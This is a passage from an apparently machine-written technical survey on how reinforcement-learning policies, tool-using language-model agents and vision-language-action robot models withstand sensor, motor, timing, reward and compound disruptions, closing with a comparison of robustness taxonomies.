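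Chen and colleagues' library can scale the noise to each reading's normal spread, which makes the errors in different sensors more comparable. But this scaling doesn't establish how much sensor noise is equivalent to a given amount of motor noise. A designer could measure both on a particular robot. If its angle sensors were accurate to half a degree, a standard deviation of 0.10 radians would be more than 11 times too large, and the ranking of the two faults might reverse at realistic strengths.

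PPO scored higher after training with reward noise at either of two levels, but the test did not include that noise. The scores therefore don't show how well the policies withstand a disruption, and the gains aren't comparable to the losses in the table.

Neither Gu and colleagues nor Wibowo and colleagues tested why the scores rose. The noise averages to zero, so it can affect only the search for the best policy, not which policy is best. PCRPO also did better on a walking robot when training included disturbances, which gives some evidence that a disruption can improve the search.

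The gain could also be due to chance. Even if reward noise had no effect, the group without noise would come last of the three groups a third of the time, and each group probably had only three training runs. More runs would show whether the gain is real. If it is, researchers could add similar randomness directly to PPO's updates to test whether the noise has to be in the rewards.

### What a high return conceals

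Even a well-run comparison of returns can miss something that matters to a robot's owner. Chen and colleagues tested this in Isaac Lab, a simulator that runs many robots in parallel on GPUs. A Franka robot arm had to pull a drawer open by more than 30 centimetres. They tested 14 conditions outside the reference training ranges, including slippery handles, heavy cabinets and delayed commands. They used three training runs per method and 128 episodes per condition.

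They also recorded a *joint-limit cost*, which measures how far the arm's joints move beyond their allowed range, and set a budget of 20 per episode.

| Method | Drawer opened | Episodes within the joint-limit budget |
|---|---|---|
| DR-PPO (domain randomisation) | 99.6% | 0% |
| SPiDR-PPO (domain randomisation with a cost limit) | 99.6% | 84% |

The two methods had the same success rate, but domain randomisation exceeded the budget in every episode. Such movements could wear out or damage the joints of a physical arm.

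The comparison doesn't show that domain randomisation is inherently unsafe. DR-PPO was trained without a joint-limit budget, so it had no incentive to stay within one. SPiDR-PPO was trained with the budget, and it also adds to the estimated cost wherever its randomised simulators predict different outcomes, which makes the policy more cautious there. Researchers would have to train DR-PPO with the same budget to find out how much this added cost helps. The percentages also don't measure the size of the violations, since an episode with a cost of 21 counts the same as one with a cost of 200.

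The researchers found a similar problem with the Unitree G1 humanoid. They measured each policy's return under five disruptions outside the training ranges, and separately recorded how often the robot stayed up for 20 seconds when its commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late. With the two policies that had the highest returns, it stayed up in only about a quarter of the delayed episodes.

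## Can one policy withstand several disruptions at once?

A robot with a noisy sensor may also have a worn motor and a slow connection to its computer. When two or more disruptions with different entry points act together, they form a *compound disruption*. A policy that copes with each disruption separately can still fail when they are combined.

### Harmless separately, harmful together

Suppose a robot's tilt grows by 10% per step if nothing corrects it, and its motors can reduce the tilt by at most one degree per step. At ten degrees, the tilt grows by one degree per step, which is the most the motors can correct, so the robot recovers from any smaller tilt and falls from any larger one. Suppose also that the policy remembers its recent commands, and that a shove tilts the robot by seven degrees.

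- With healthy motors and no delay, the robot recovers, because seven is less than ten.
- If commands take effect three steps late, the tilt reaches 9.3 degrees before the first correction. The robot still recovers.
- If the motors have only 85% of their strength, the limit drops to 8.5 degrees. The robot still recovers.
- With both faults, the tilt reaches 9.3 degrees while the limit is 8.5, so the robot falls.

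The two faults together would do no harm without the shove. The robot survives any two of these three disruptions, so testing them one at a time and in pairs would not reveal the failure.

Disruptions can also partly cancel each other. A weak motor matters less on a light robot, and once a robot has fallen, further disruptions do little to worsen its performance.

The number of possible tests grows as quickly as the number of adversary strengths a designer might tune. With six entry points and four severities each, testing one disruption at a time takes 24 tests. If each entry point can also be left undisturbed, there are 15,625 combinations. Chen and colleagues used 20 episodes and five training runs per condition in *RobustRLlib*. At that rate, testing one method on every combination would take about 1.6 million episodes.

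Testing every pair of settings adds only 240 tests to the original 24. A standard statistical design covers every pair in 25 tests by varying all six entry points at once. But the average test would disrupt nearly five of them, so if every policy failed, nobody could tell which pair caused the failures.

Varying two quantities together can reveal effects that varying each alone would miss. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on an 11-by-11 grid of masses and friction values, each from 0.2 to 1.8 times normal. Varying one quantity at a time would have covered only 20 of the 120 changed conditions. On Ant, the paper's method did better than the alternatives where mass was normal or lower and friction was normal or higher, and most of those conditions change both quantities. Mass and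 friction are both part of the dynamics, though, so the test did not combine different kinds of disruption.

### What the compound tests found

Chen and colleagues based two compound disruptions in *RobustRLlib* on the settings of real sim-to-real projects. The Hopper disruption comes from OmniH2O, a system for controlling a humanoid remotely. The disruption for Pusher, an arm that pushes an object to a goal, comes from Peng and colleagues' work on randomised physics. In the table, "×" means a multiple of the normal value.

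| Entry point | Hopper | Pusher |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Friction ×0.38–1.06, masses ×0.81–1.17, motor strength ×0.84–1.14, pushes of 119 newtons | Arm masses ×0.03–32, object mass ×0.11–3.8, damping ×0.02–1,800, motor strength ×0.18–5.7 |
| Observation | None | Noise at 12.5% of each reading's normal spread |
| Action | Random torque errors | None |
| Timing | Commands 8 to 16 milliseconds late | Irregular time between actions |
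| Task | None | Goal moved by 25 cm |

The strongest online method tested was ATLA-SA-PPO, and the strongest offline one was RORL, which discourages abrupt changes in the policy and its value estimates. Both fell below half of their undisturbed scores when disruptions were combined, and each combination lowered scores more than any of its disruptions did alone. Changed dynamics did the most harm on both tasks, Hopper and Pusher. The second most harmful disruption was delay on Hopper, where a late correction makes the robot fall, and the moved goal on Pusher.

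These results don't show that the disruptions made one another worse. Delay alone reduced Hopper's score to about a third, and changed dynamics did even more harm, so the combined score would probably have been very low without any interaction. A better check is to multiply the shares of its score that a policy keeps under each disruption alone, then compare the product with the share it keeps under both. If a policy keeps 80% with a delay and 70% with sensor noise, we might expect it to keep about 56% with both. If it kept only 20%, that would be good evidence of an interaction.

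Dynamics may also dominate on Pusher because this test varies them so widely. It scales the arm's masses from 3% to 32 times normal, while Peng and colleagues scaled them from a quarter to four times normal.

The choice of methods also limits the test, because both were designed for observation errors. The test left out DR-SAC, which had led on Hopper under changed dynamics and late commands. Neither tested policy had trained on the combined disruptions, whereas Peng and colleagues' arm had trained on many factors at once. The test is therefore good evidence that broad protection doesn't appear by itself, but it doesn't show much about what a policy could learn from training on the disruptions together.

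The drawer-opening task in the same library gives a more encouraging result. In each of its 14 test conditions, one quantity moved outside its training range while the others varied within theirs. In one condition, commands arrived 67 milliseconds late, twice the longest delay in training, while friction, mass, damping and the arm's control settings varied. Across the 14 conditions, the policy trained with domain randomisation opened the drawer almost every time, though never within the joint-limit budget. So a policy can complete a task under disrupted timing and dynamics together when its training includes both. The test did not include sensor errors or changes in the drawer's location.

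*OmniPiano* used PPO to train a simulated three-handed robot to play Beethoven's *Für Elise*, adding noise first to the observations, then also to the rewards, the actions, gravity and finally the hands' starting positions. Performance fell with each addition.

The disruptions were always added in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a combination from the effect of the disruption added last. When *OmniPiano* tested disruptions separately, errors in actions and hand positions did the most damage, so the drop after hand-position errors were added last might be just what those errors would cause alone. Five disruptions can form 31 combinations, counting single ones, and this experiment covered five, using only plain PPO. The benchmark's robust methods faced action noise and reward noise in separate experiments, so we don't know whether any of them would have coped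 better with both at once.

### More varied adversaries

One way to broaden adversarial training is to use several adversaries. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky et al., 2020) extends RARL, which trains a policy against a single learned adversary. Its adversaries start from different weights and learn in parallel, and the policy trains against one drawn at random, so it can't just overfit to a single adversary.

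The adversaries in a population may behave differently but still all disrupt the same part of the system. In Glossop and colleagues' cart-pole tests, for example, every adversary altered the cart's commands, and the training gave little protection against other kinds of disruption. A population with one adversary for each place a disruption can enter would be a more direct way to train for compound disruptions.

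Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, limit how much the adversary can change the disturbance from one step to the next. They point out that earlier methods usually treat the disturbance at each step as independent, while real disturbances tend to persist. Suppose an adversary can shift a tilt reading by up to two degrees in either direction. If it chooses each shift independently, the error can jump from −2 to +2 degrees in one step. If the error can change by only 0.1 degrees per step, the same swing takes 40 steps and resembles a sensor drifting as it warms up.

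Liang and colleagues' method, GRAD, treats training as a game between the policy and an adversary, in which the policy has incomplete information. It searches for an approximate equilibrium, where neither side can gain much by changing its strategy alone. They report that GRAD was more robust than earlier methods to attacks in different domains, whether or not the attacks were linked over time.

Linking the errors over time gives the adversary fewer options, so a policy with a worst-case guarantee against independent errors of up to two degrees would also withstand slowly drifting errors of the same size. GRAD can still help because learned policies have no such guarantee, and because preparing for impossible jumps may make a policy too cautious. But a policy that withstands several kinds of attack one at a time may still fail when they are combined.

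### Random actions and regular movements

Other methods try to protect a policy without specifying a disruption at all. *Maximum-entropy* training, the basis of SAC, rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied:

maximise expected reward + α × entropy of the policy's actions

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize its reward plus its entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, weighted by a coefficient α. In 2021, Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine proved that this training protects a policy against certain changes to the rewards and, with an adjusted reward, to the dynamics.

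A single decision shows how this works for rewards, taking α as 1. Suppose two actions each earn 1, and an adversary can reduce their rewards by d₁ and d₂ as long as

e^d₁ + e^d₂ ≤ 2

The adversary can then reduce one reward only by increasing the other. If the policy always takes the first action, the adversary can reduce its reward by almost log 2, or about 0.69. No permitted change lowers the average reward of a policy that chooses by coin toss. The coin toss also has an entropy of log 2, so the entropy bonus matches the protection the coin toss provides.

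The set of disruptions the theorem covers follows from the mathematics of entropy, so it may not match a particular robot's errors. The theorem also doesn't cover late commands, and SAC nearly always failed on Hopper when Lee and colleagues delayed its feedback. In *OmniPiano*, SAC held up better than PPO under action and reward noise, but the paper suggests that SAC's more stable way of learning from stored data may be partly responsible.

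Two methods from 2025 instead encourage regular, predictable movement. You, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, train a second network to guess each action from the previous action and the states before and after it. The policy then receives a modified reward:

r + α log q(action)

Here q is the probability that the second network assigned to the action the policy took. A regular gait is easy to predict, so it earns a higher reward. You, Wang and Liu expect such a gait to react less to small errors. They built the method on SAC and compared the two on six simulated robots, with 20 training runs each. The table shows the share of its undisturbed score that each method kept.

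| Test | With the predictability reward | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Half the normal mass | 75.5% | 69.7% |
| 1.5 times the normal mass | 80.3% | 73.2% |
| Strongest action noise | 90.1% | 89.1% |
| Strongest observation noise | 78.8% | 77.7% |

The new method helped with changed masses but made little difference under the strongest noise. RPC, an earlier method based on simplicity, kept slightly more of its score in both tests at that noise level. With milder observation noise, the new method scored 0.92 on a normalised scale and SAC scored 0.72. Most of this gap existed without noise, since the new method kept 93% of its undisturbed score and SAC kept 91%.

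*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewards predictability over the whole movement. *Total correlation* is how many fewer bits it takes to describe all the states and actions together than to describe each one separately. Suppose a robot chooses its first foot by tossing a coin and then alternates left and right for 100 steps. Describing each step separately takes 100 bits, but describing them together takes only one, because the first step determines the rest. The total correlation is therefore 99 bits. If the robot chose a foot at random every time, or always used the left foot, the total correlation would be zero. The method therefore favours movements that vary in a regular pattern.

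Across eight simulated tasks, this method scored highest on average under observation noise and action noise. It also scored highest when masses changed slightly, but not when they changed a lot. According to the paper, the objective biases the policy towards *open-loop* behaviour, where it follows a planned pattern without reacting to every sensor reading. Ignoring small sensor errors can help, but a robot may need to depart from its pattern after a hard shove.

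Both studies tested mass, action noise and observation noise separately, so they provide evidence that a policy can withstand each kind of disruption alone, but not that it can withstand several at once. They also complicate the theory that randomness makes policies robust, because both added a reward for predictability to SAC and improved on it. Randomness and predictability can still both contribute to robustness, since both methods kept SAC's entropy bonus, which rewards randomness.

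### Calculating joint effects

Control engineers have a more exact approach for linear systems, where effects are proportional to their causes. A textbook example is a satellite that spins about one axis and uses two motors to control its rotation about the other two. Let e₁ and e₂ be the fractional errors in the motors' strength. For one particular satellite and controller, the system is stable as long as both motors push in the right direction and

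1 + e₁ + e₂ + 101e₁e₂ > 0

If the second motor is accurate, the satellite remains stable even when the first delivers ten times its intended torque, or only 5% of it. But if one motor is 10% too strong and the other 10% too weak, the left-hand side becomes 1 − 1.01 = −0.01, and the satellite goes out of control. Testing one motor at a time would miss this failure.

*Structured uncertainty* analysis is designed to find such combinations. The engineer lists each source of error, which can be in the sensors, motors or dynamics, with its own limit, then calculates the factor by which all the limits can grow before some combination of errors makes the system unstable. For the satellite, if each motor can be wrong by 5%, that factor is about two, because the first combination that makes it unstable appears at errors of just under 10%.

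The exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so engineers usually calculate upper and lower bounds instead. A bigger obstacle for robots is that neural networks and foot impacts aren't linear. Engineers can apply the analysis to small movements around one posture, but the guarantee doesn't cover a whole walk.

Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fuz-RL*, try to bring joint effects into reinforcement learning with safety limits. They argue that several sources of uncertainty often do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects, and represent this with the rule

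m(A and B) = m(A) + m(B) + λ m(A) m(B)

Here m is the weight given to an uncertainty, and a positive λ makes the joint weight larger than the sum of the separate weights. During training, the algorithm adds noise of several strengths to the next state, estimates the state's value at each strength, and combines the estimates using these weights. Wan and colleagues report that this improved the safety and performance of three existing methods under errors in observations, actions and dynamics.

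The interaction term probably doesn't explain the improvement. The weights apply to different strengths of noise in the same state, not to different entry points. The paper also describes a network whose output weights add up to 1, and the total joint weight must equal 1 as well. With two weights of 0.5, the rule becomes 1 = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25λ, so λ must be zero, and the same is true with more weights. If the software follows this description, the method takes an ordinary weighted average of the estimates and adds essentially no extra harm for combinations.

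### What breadth costs

Protecting a policy against more disruptions can make it too cautious, but the broader methods here didn't always lower ordinary performance. Chen, Liu and colleagues' method earned the highest reward on Ant without disturbances, and You, Wang and Liu's policies scored 918 on a four-legged walking task, compared with 738 for SAC. These gains may come from better learning in general. Nobody has shown that these methods withstand compound disruptions, so the results don't show how much that protection would lower ordinary performance.

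Training several adversaries leaves less of a fixed budget for training the policy. In *RobustRLlib*'s drawer task, ATLA divided 157 million simulated steps equally between training the policy and training its adversary. If those steps were split equally among the policy and six adversaries, the policy would get only a seventh of them.

Combining existing methods also takes design work. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) trains policies to handle motors whose strength is wrong by a fixed factor throughout an episode. According to the paper, handling delays, or motors that reach their maximum output, would require reformulating the method. The paper leaves combining it with methods for faulty observations to future work.

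The best evidence that one policy can withstand several disruptions at once comes from policies that trained on those disruptions, such as the ones controlling Peng and colleagues' arm and the drawer-opening robot. Glossop and colleagues' cart-pole policy may be an exception, since it trained only with varied masses and lengths but coped with noise in both observations and actions.

Researchers could test whether a policy must train on combined disruptions to withstand them. They could train one policy with sensor errors in some episodes and delays in others, and a second policy with both at once. If the first did as well as the second when both disruptions occurred together, designers could train a policy on one disruption at a time instead of on thousands of combinations.

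## Do language-model and vision-language-action agents show the same weakness?

Most of the policies discussed so far learned one task from scratch. Large pretrained models train first on huge collections of text, images or robot demonstrations, then on a particular task. Such varied data could act as a broad form of domain randomisation, so these models might be less specialised. Researchers have begun to test this on language models that operate software and on vision-language-action models that move robots.

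### A simulator made of software

A tool-using agent is a language model that receives a request and a list of software tools, each with a name, a description and a set of inputs. If a user asks for a bank balance, the agent might write a call to a tool named QueryBalance. Another program runs the call and returns the result as text.

The "simulator" here is the set of tasks on which developers train and test the model. In these tasks, requests are usually well written, each tool has a unique name, and every tool call works. In deployment, users make typos, two servers offer tools with the same name, and services fail. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) treat this difference as a sim-to-real gap in *AgentRobustBench*. They took 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks and altered them in 22 ways, based mainly on bug reports from real agent software.

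They tested 20 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's o4-mini. Accuracy on the unaltered tasks ranged from 52% to 78%. The last column below averages the drop over all 21 models. ("Transition" is their word for the dynamics.)

| Component | Types | What changes | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 4 | Typing errors in the request; rewording of the request, the tool descriptions or the input descriptions | 3 points |
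| Action | 6 | Extra tools, with the same name as the right one or a similar purpose | 15 points |
| Reward | 6 | An extra tool, with confusing names or descriptions of cost and speed | 41 points |
| Transition | 6 | The first call returns an error, such as a timeout or a rejected login | 29 points |

Larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen3-14B made the right call after an error in 50% of cases, while the larger Qwen3-32B managed 38%.

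The deployment side of this gap is simulated too, since the errors are fixed messages that the test software inserts. Some of the original bugs were also outside the model's control. In one report, two tools with the same name made the agent software freeze, but the benchmark instead tests whether the model picks the right tool.

### What is a reward disruption for a tool-using agent?

In one type of reward disruption in AgentRobustBench, the user asks for a cheap option, and an added tool has "Budget" in its name but a higher cost in its description. The model reads all of this before it acts, so we could just as well call it a misleading observation. The benchmark's reward disruptions don't alter the score an agent learns from.

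The contrast between harmless observation changes and harmful reward changes therefore depends partly on how the changes are labeled, since both alter text that the model reads. The observation edits are designed to preserve meaning, and the instructions for generating typing errors forbid changes to numbers and names. A robot policy would also appear robust in a test where sensor noise never hid anything important.

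Two of the six reward types also change which answer counts as correct. In one task, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the original version has a tool named country_info.capital. The altered version adds a tool named cou_info.cap and marks it as correct. A model that still calls the original tool scores zero, although the question is the same and the original tool would presumably answer it.

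No model scored above 22% on either of these abbreviated-name types, and accuracy fell by an average of 55 points. On the other four reward types, it fell by 31 points, about as much as after failed calls. o4-mini's accuracy fell by 60 points on the abbreviated-name types and 13 points on the other four. Without the abbreviated names, reward disruptions would lower o4-mini's accuracy slightly less than extra tools do.

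The action category is also only a rough match. The software equivalent of a faulty motor would be a tool call that loses one of its inputs on the way, whereas an extra tool changes the list of actions the agent can choose from. Zhou and colleagues list eight more failures that don't fit cleanly into their four components or need more test software. One is a tool that reports success but changes nothing. They classify it under reward, though a command without effect looks more like a change in the dynamics.

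The size of each drop also depends on which tasks are counted. The action and reward tests leave out all 51 tasks from one of the source benchmarks, while the unaltered score includes them. This may be why MUA-RL-32B scored higher with some of the duplicate tools present (74%) than on the unaltered tasks (68%). Zhou and colleagues suggest instead that the duplicates helped the model tell tools apart.

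### When trying again is the right answer

After an error, the model gets one more turn. It earns full credit for making the correct call and nothing for replying only in text. This scoring is reasonable after a timeout, where one model failed because it asked the user to provide a login token again. It is less reasonable when, according to the error message, the login details are invalid or expired, because asking the user for new ones would be sensible but scores zero.

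This scoring rule may explain much of why some errors lowered accuracy more than others. Rejected logins lowered it by an average of 49 points and "too many requests" errors by 43, compared with 15 for timeouts. The test measures persistence, which isn't always what a user wants. If a payment goes through but its confirmation times out, retrying could pay the bill twice.

Persistence also helps less when the fault lasts. A three-billion-parameter model called ToolRL recovered from a single timeout in 48% of cases, but in only 15% when the error could recur up to three times.

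### Training on altered tasks

Zhou and colleagues then applied domain randomisation to tool use. Their method, ToolRL-DR, keeps ToolRL's starting model and learning algorithm but replaces its roughly 4,000 clean training examples with altered ones covering the 16 observation, action and reward types. They left out failed calls because these occur only while a tool is running. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

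| Test | Starting model | Trained on clean tasks | Trained on altered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 60.8 | 63.8 | 64.3 |
| Observation | 59.4 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| Action | 41.3 | 49.5 | 49.6 |
| Reward | 16.2 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Transition | 37.1 | 32.3 | 41.2 |

Reward accuracy improved most, though it was still less than half the unaltered score. Action accuracy didn't improve, even though training included the same kinds of extra tools. Zhou and colleagues suspect the model is too small to tell duplicates apart. But clean training had already raised action accuracy by eight points, so the model's size may not be the only limit.

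Recovery from failed calls also improved, although neither training set included failed calls. Zhou and colleagues report that altered training closed about 27% of this gap, which they attribute to the model trying again more often. Their counts support this. Out of 1,194 attempts, the model trained on clean tasks gave up 380 times and made a wrong call 428 times. With altered training, it gave up about 140 fewer times, made about 34 more wrong calls, and succeeded about 106 more times.

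However, about half of this improvement only restores an ability that clean training had weakened. The starting model recovered in 37% of cases, compared with 32% after training on clean tasks and 41% after training on altered ones. A second model, trained on an equal mix of clean and altered tasks, recovered about as often as the one trained only on altered tasks, so the improvement is less likely to come from a lucky training run.

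A separate experiment measured carry-over more directly by comparing a model trained only on observation and action changes with one trained on the same number of examples that also included reward changes.

| Training | Accuracy on reward changes |
|---|---|
| Clean tasks | 18.8% |
| Observation and action changes | 23.0% |
| Observation, action and reward changes | 30.3% |

A little over a third of the total gain came without any reward changes in training, so some protection carried over, but training with the disruption itself added more.

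Zhou and colleagues also tested the model trained on clean tasks with one combined disruption, a misleading tool plus typing errors. Accuracy with the misleading tool was 6.9%, with or without the typing errors. The model was already failing 93% of the time and couldn't get much worse, so we can learn little about compound disruptions from this result.

### From images and instructions to motion

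A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction such as "open the drawer" and produces robot movements. Developers usually pretrain it on large sets of images, text and demonstrations, then fine-tune it for particular tasks.

Chen and colleagues used RobustRLlib to test π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations of a two-armed robot inserting a battery into a computer mouse, then varied eight factors in simulation. The policy kept 0.95 of its undisturbed performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 0.33 under the strongest image blur.

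Changing the brightness altered the images about seven times as much as blur did but did almost no damage, so the amount of change in the image doesn't explain the damage. Blur removes edges and fine detail, which a robot presumably needs to line up a battery, while a darker image can keep them.

Chen and colleagues found the reverse on simpler robots, where changed dynamics did the most harm. They conclude that changes to the scene matter more to VLAs than physical changes. But the test covers one fine-tuned model on one task, and it measures how closely the joints followed a recorded demonstration, not whether the robot inserted the battery. The arms' motor controllers may also correct for much of the change in gravity without help from the policy. Blur could equally count as an observation disruption, since it doesn't change the scene.

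### Fine-tuning a robot model to resist noise

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, fine-tune a pretrained VLA by reinforcement learning with two added penalties:

total loss = PPO loss + α × input sensitivity + β × policy change

Input sensitivity measures how sharply an action's probability changes when the observation changes slightly. Policy change is the squared difference between the new policy's average actions and the previous one's. The robot also trains with noise in its observations and actions. In one variant, RobustVLA-C, the noise increases when the success rate is high and decreases when it is low, much like automatic domain randomisation.

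The sensitivity penalty has a clear purpose, but the second penalty has a weaker link to faulty motors. In the paper's theorem, the upper limit on the loss from action noise is the size of all policy updates plus a term for the noise itself. The second penalty reduces only the size of the updates. This may steady the training, but the theorem doesn't show that the finished policy tolerates faulty motors any better.

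Zhang and colleagues tested five image disruptions and three strengths of action noise on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The table shows success rates in per cent for four of the models. OpenVLA-OFT learns only from demonstrations, RIPT-VLA also uses reinforcement learning but has neither penalty, and GEVRM uses its own training method to resist image changes.

| Disruption | GEVRM | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | RobustVLA |
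|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image shifted | 46.4 | 40.2 | 39.5 | 42.1 |
| Image rotated | 57.9 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| Colours changed | 56.4 | 95.9 | 95.1 | 95.6 |
| View partly blocked | 59.8 | 95.2 | 95.0 | 95.7 |
| Parts of image erased | 63.3 | 96.4 | 95.6 | 96.9 |
| Action noise of 0.1 | not reported | 87.4 | 84.7 | 88.5 |
| Action noise of 0.3 | not reported | 20.7 | 18.8 | 22.7 |

RobustVLA's lead over the best alternative is small, and the results include no measure of variation between training runs. The differences between disruptions are much larger. Three of the models handled new colours and missing parts of the image almost perfectly but failed more than half the time when the image shifted. GEVRM did best on shifted images but much worse than the others on everything else it was scored on. Some policies in the RL-ViGen results also handled colour changes but not a moved camera.

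One test combined image rotation with action noise of 0.1. RobustVLA-C succeeded in 82.1% of attempts, compared with 82.8% under rotation alone, so the added noise did almost no harm. The older OpenVLA model succeeded in 41.6% of attempts with rotated images, 53.6% with noisy actions, and 10.8% with both. If the two effects were independent, it should have succeeded in at least 22% of attempts with both. That estimate is rough because it uses averages over four groups of tasks, but it suggests that the two disruptions made each other worse.

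RobustVLA trains with noise at both entry points, so these results don't show that robustness carries over to an entry point where the policy hasn't trained with noise. Zhang and colleagues leave changed dynamics and outside forces to future work, and neither they nor Chen and colleagues altered the wording of the instructions. Chen and colleagues cite work on the wider range of changes such robots may face, including new objects, viewpoints, layouts and instructions. That work includes *LIBERO-Plus*, a 2025 robustness analysis of VLAs by Fei and colleagues.

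### Does pretraining remove the specialisation?

The evidence suggests that pretraining makes some disruptions nearly harmless but leaves others very damaging. This is probably because internet text includes typing errors and many ways to phrase a request, but few examples of what to do when a particular tool rejects a login. If so, variety in pretraining protects a model as variety in a simulator does, mainly against the kinds of disruption it includes.

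The weak points also differ from model to model. Qwen3.5-9B lost no accuracy after a timeout but 44 points after an unreadable reply from a tool. o4-mini lost only 4 points after an unreadable reply but 64 after a "too many requests" error. Both errors belong to the transition category, so a single score for that category would hide the difference.

Later training can also erase most of the ability to recover from errors that a model gained in pretraining. The starting three-billion-parameter model made the right call after an error in 37% of cases, while a version that learned only by copying clean examples did so in at most 4%.

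None of these studies compares the same network with and without pretraining on the same task, so they can't show that pretraining moved a weakness from one disruption to another. They also didn't test the strongest models of late 2026. The only closed model that Zhou and colleagues tested, o4-mini, is far weaker than the current leaders, which may recover from failed calls much more reliably.

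## What would a standard taxonomy of robustness need to cover?

A standard taxonomy should lead two researchers who study the same disruption to describe it in the same way. Several groups have proposed schemes, but they disagree about how to classify even a noisy motor. The same term can also refer to different disruptions. Zhou and colleagues count a misleadingly named software tool as a reward disruption, while in robotics benchmarks the term means an error in the score from which the agent learns. Two papers could therefore both report "robustness to reward disruptions" without having tested anything similar.

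### The existing schemes

Most schemes sort disruptions by where they act. *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues, 2021) sorts them by the element of the MDP they change: the set of states, the set of actions, the reward function, the transition probabilities or the distribution of starting states. A completely jammed joint, for instance, removes some of the robot's actions. An ordinary MDP assumes that the agent sees the true state, so this list has no separate element for a faulty sensor.

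*Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Moos, Hansel and colleagues, 2022) sorts robust methods into four classes, which address uncertain transitions and rewards, disturbances, uncertain actions, and uncertain observations. The last class covers sensor errors. However, the taxonomy groups rewards with transitions, even though of the two, only a change in transitions, such as a wet floor, can make a policy fail after training.

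The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* distinguishes what an adversary perturbs from which component of the environment this alters. The adversary can perturb the observation, the action, the current state, the transition or the next state. Perturbing the observation alters the observation function, and perturbing any of the others alters the dynamics. The survey leaves out rewards because the agent uses them only during training.

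Other schemes add information about the test. According to Wibowo and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues organised a 2023 survey around zero-shot generalisation, which is how well a policy works in new conditions without further training. Gu and colleagues record how a disruption arises, such as by chance or through an adversary, and how often it acts. Chen and colleagues give the most practical detail. They describe every disruption in RobustRLlib with seven fields:

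(source, factor, mode, magnitude, resampling rule, schedule, seed)

The source is where the disruption enters, and the factor is the quantity that changes, such as gravity. The mode is how the change arises. The resampling rule determines whether the program draws a new value at every step, once per episode, or keeps a fixed value. An optional schedule varies the disruption over time, and the seed lets another researcher reproduce the same random draws. One test, for example, pushes Hopper's torso in a random direction with 60 newtons for 12 steps out of every 250. Another laboratory could repeat the test from this description, but not from the label "external disturbance" alone.

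### Splitting one step into five factors

Wibowo and colleagues derive their categories from the probability of everything that happens in one time step: the state s, the observation o, the action a, the next state s′ and the reward r. This probability splits into a product:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

The chain rule of probability would also include o in the last two factors. We can drop it because the physical world responds to the robot's true state and action, regardless of the sensor readings. Each of the factors can change.

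| Factor | Component | Example in the walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| p(s) | Starting state | The robot starts on a ramp |
| p(o \| s) | Observation mechanism | The tilt sensor reads two degrees low |
| p(a \| s, o) | Policy implementation | A cheaper processor rounds the network's numbers |
| p(s′ \| s, a) | Dynamics | The floor is wet |
| p(r \| s, a, s′) | Reward mechanism | A collision costs nothing |

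The starting state is a separate component only at the beginning of an episode. After that, each state results from the previous step, so the dynamics account for it.

In this scheme, a *distributional shift* requires a change in at least one of the rules that generate these factors. Obstacles that move one square per step under a fixed rule don't count as a shift, even though the scene looks different at every step. If they start to move two squares per step, the dynamics have shifted. Learning doesn't count either, although a policy that has learned something new will visit different states. This definition excludes a common use of the term in offline reinforcement learning, where researchers often say "distributional shift" when a new policy chooses actions that the recorded data barely cover. That can happen while the environment stays the same.

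Wibowo and colleagues classify studies by which components change and by *interaction regime*, meaning whether conditions change between training and use, during continuing interaction, or both. Both happen, for example, if a real motor starts out weaker than the simulated one and then wears further while the robot is still learning. Of the 11 published studies they classified, six tested a change between training and use, three tested a change during interaction, and two tested both.

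### Where the schemes disagree

The same disruption can receive a different label in each of the three most recent schemes.

| Disruption | Gu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Wibowo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors in the commands | Action | Action | Dynamics |
| An object has a new colour | Environment | Semantics (the scene or goal) | Starting state |
| Commands take effect late | No clear place | Latency | No single factor |

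The disagreement about commands comes from the definition of an action. Wibowo and colleagues let *a* stand for the command before the noise, so the noise is part of the dynamics. But their paper is inconsistent, because it also describes the third factor as producing the "executed action" and includes "hardware execution" among the possible changes in policy implementation. The same motor noise could therefore count as a change in how the policy runs.

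How we classify the new colour also depends on what we include in the state. If the state includes the scene's appearance, repainting an object changes the starting state, and a light that moves during the episode changes the dynamics. A moved camera changes the observation mechanism. Chen and colleagues group colour, lighting and camera changes under semantics, which makes sense for studying how a policy copes with unfamiliar images. The five-factor scheme is more useful for finding out what made the images unfamiliar.

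Delay is harder to classify because a late command comes from an earlier step and so doesn't appear in p(s′ | s, a). Methods for delays add the waiting commands to the state, which turns the delay into a change in the dynamics. But to compare the delayed robot with the undelayed one, we then have to describe both with the enlarged state. Chen and colleagues avoid this by giving timing its own category, with separate settings for late observations, late commands and variation in how long the robot holds each command.

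Distinguishing between perturbing and altering removes much of the disagreement. A record could list noise as perturbing the action and altering the dynamics, which would make both labels for the noisy motor correct. It would also have to define the state and specify whether "action" means the command or the motor's response to it.

### What each record should contain

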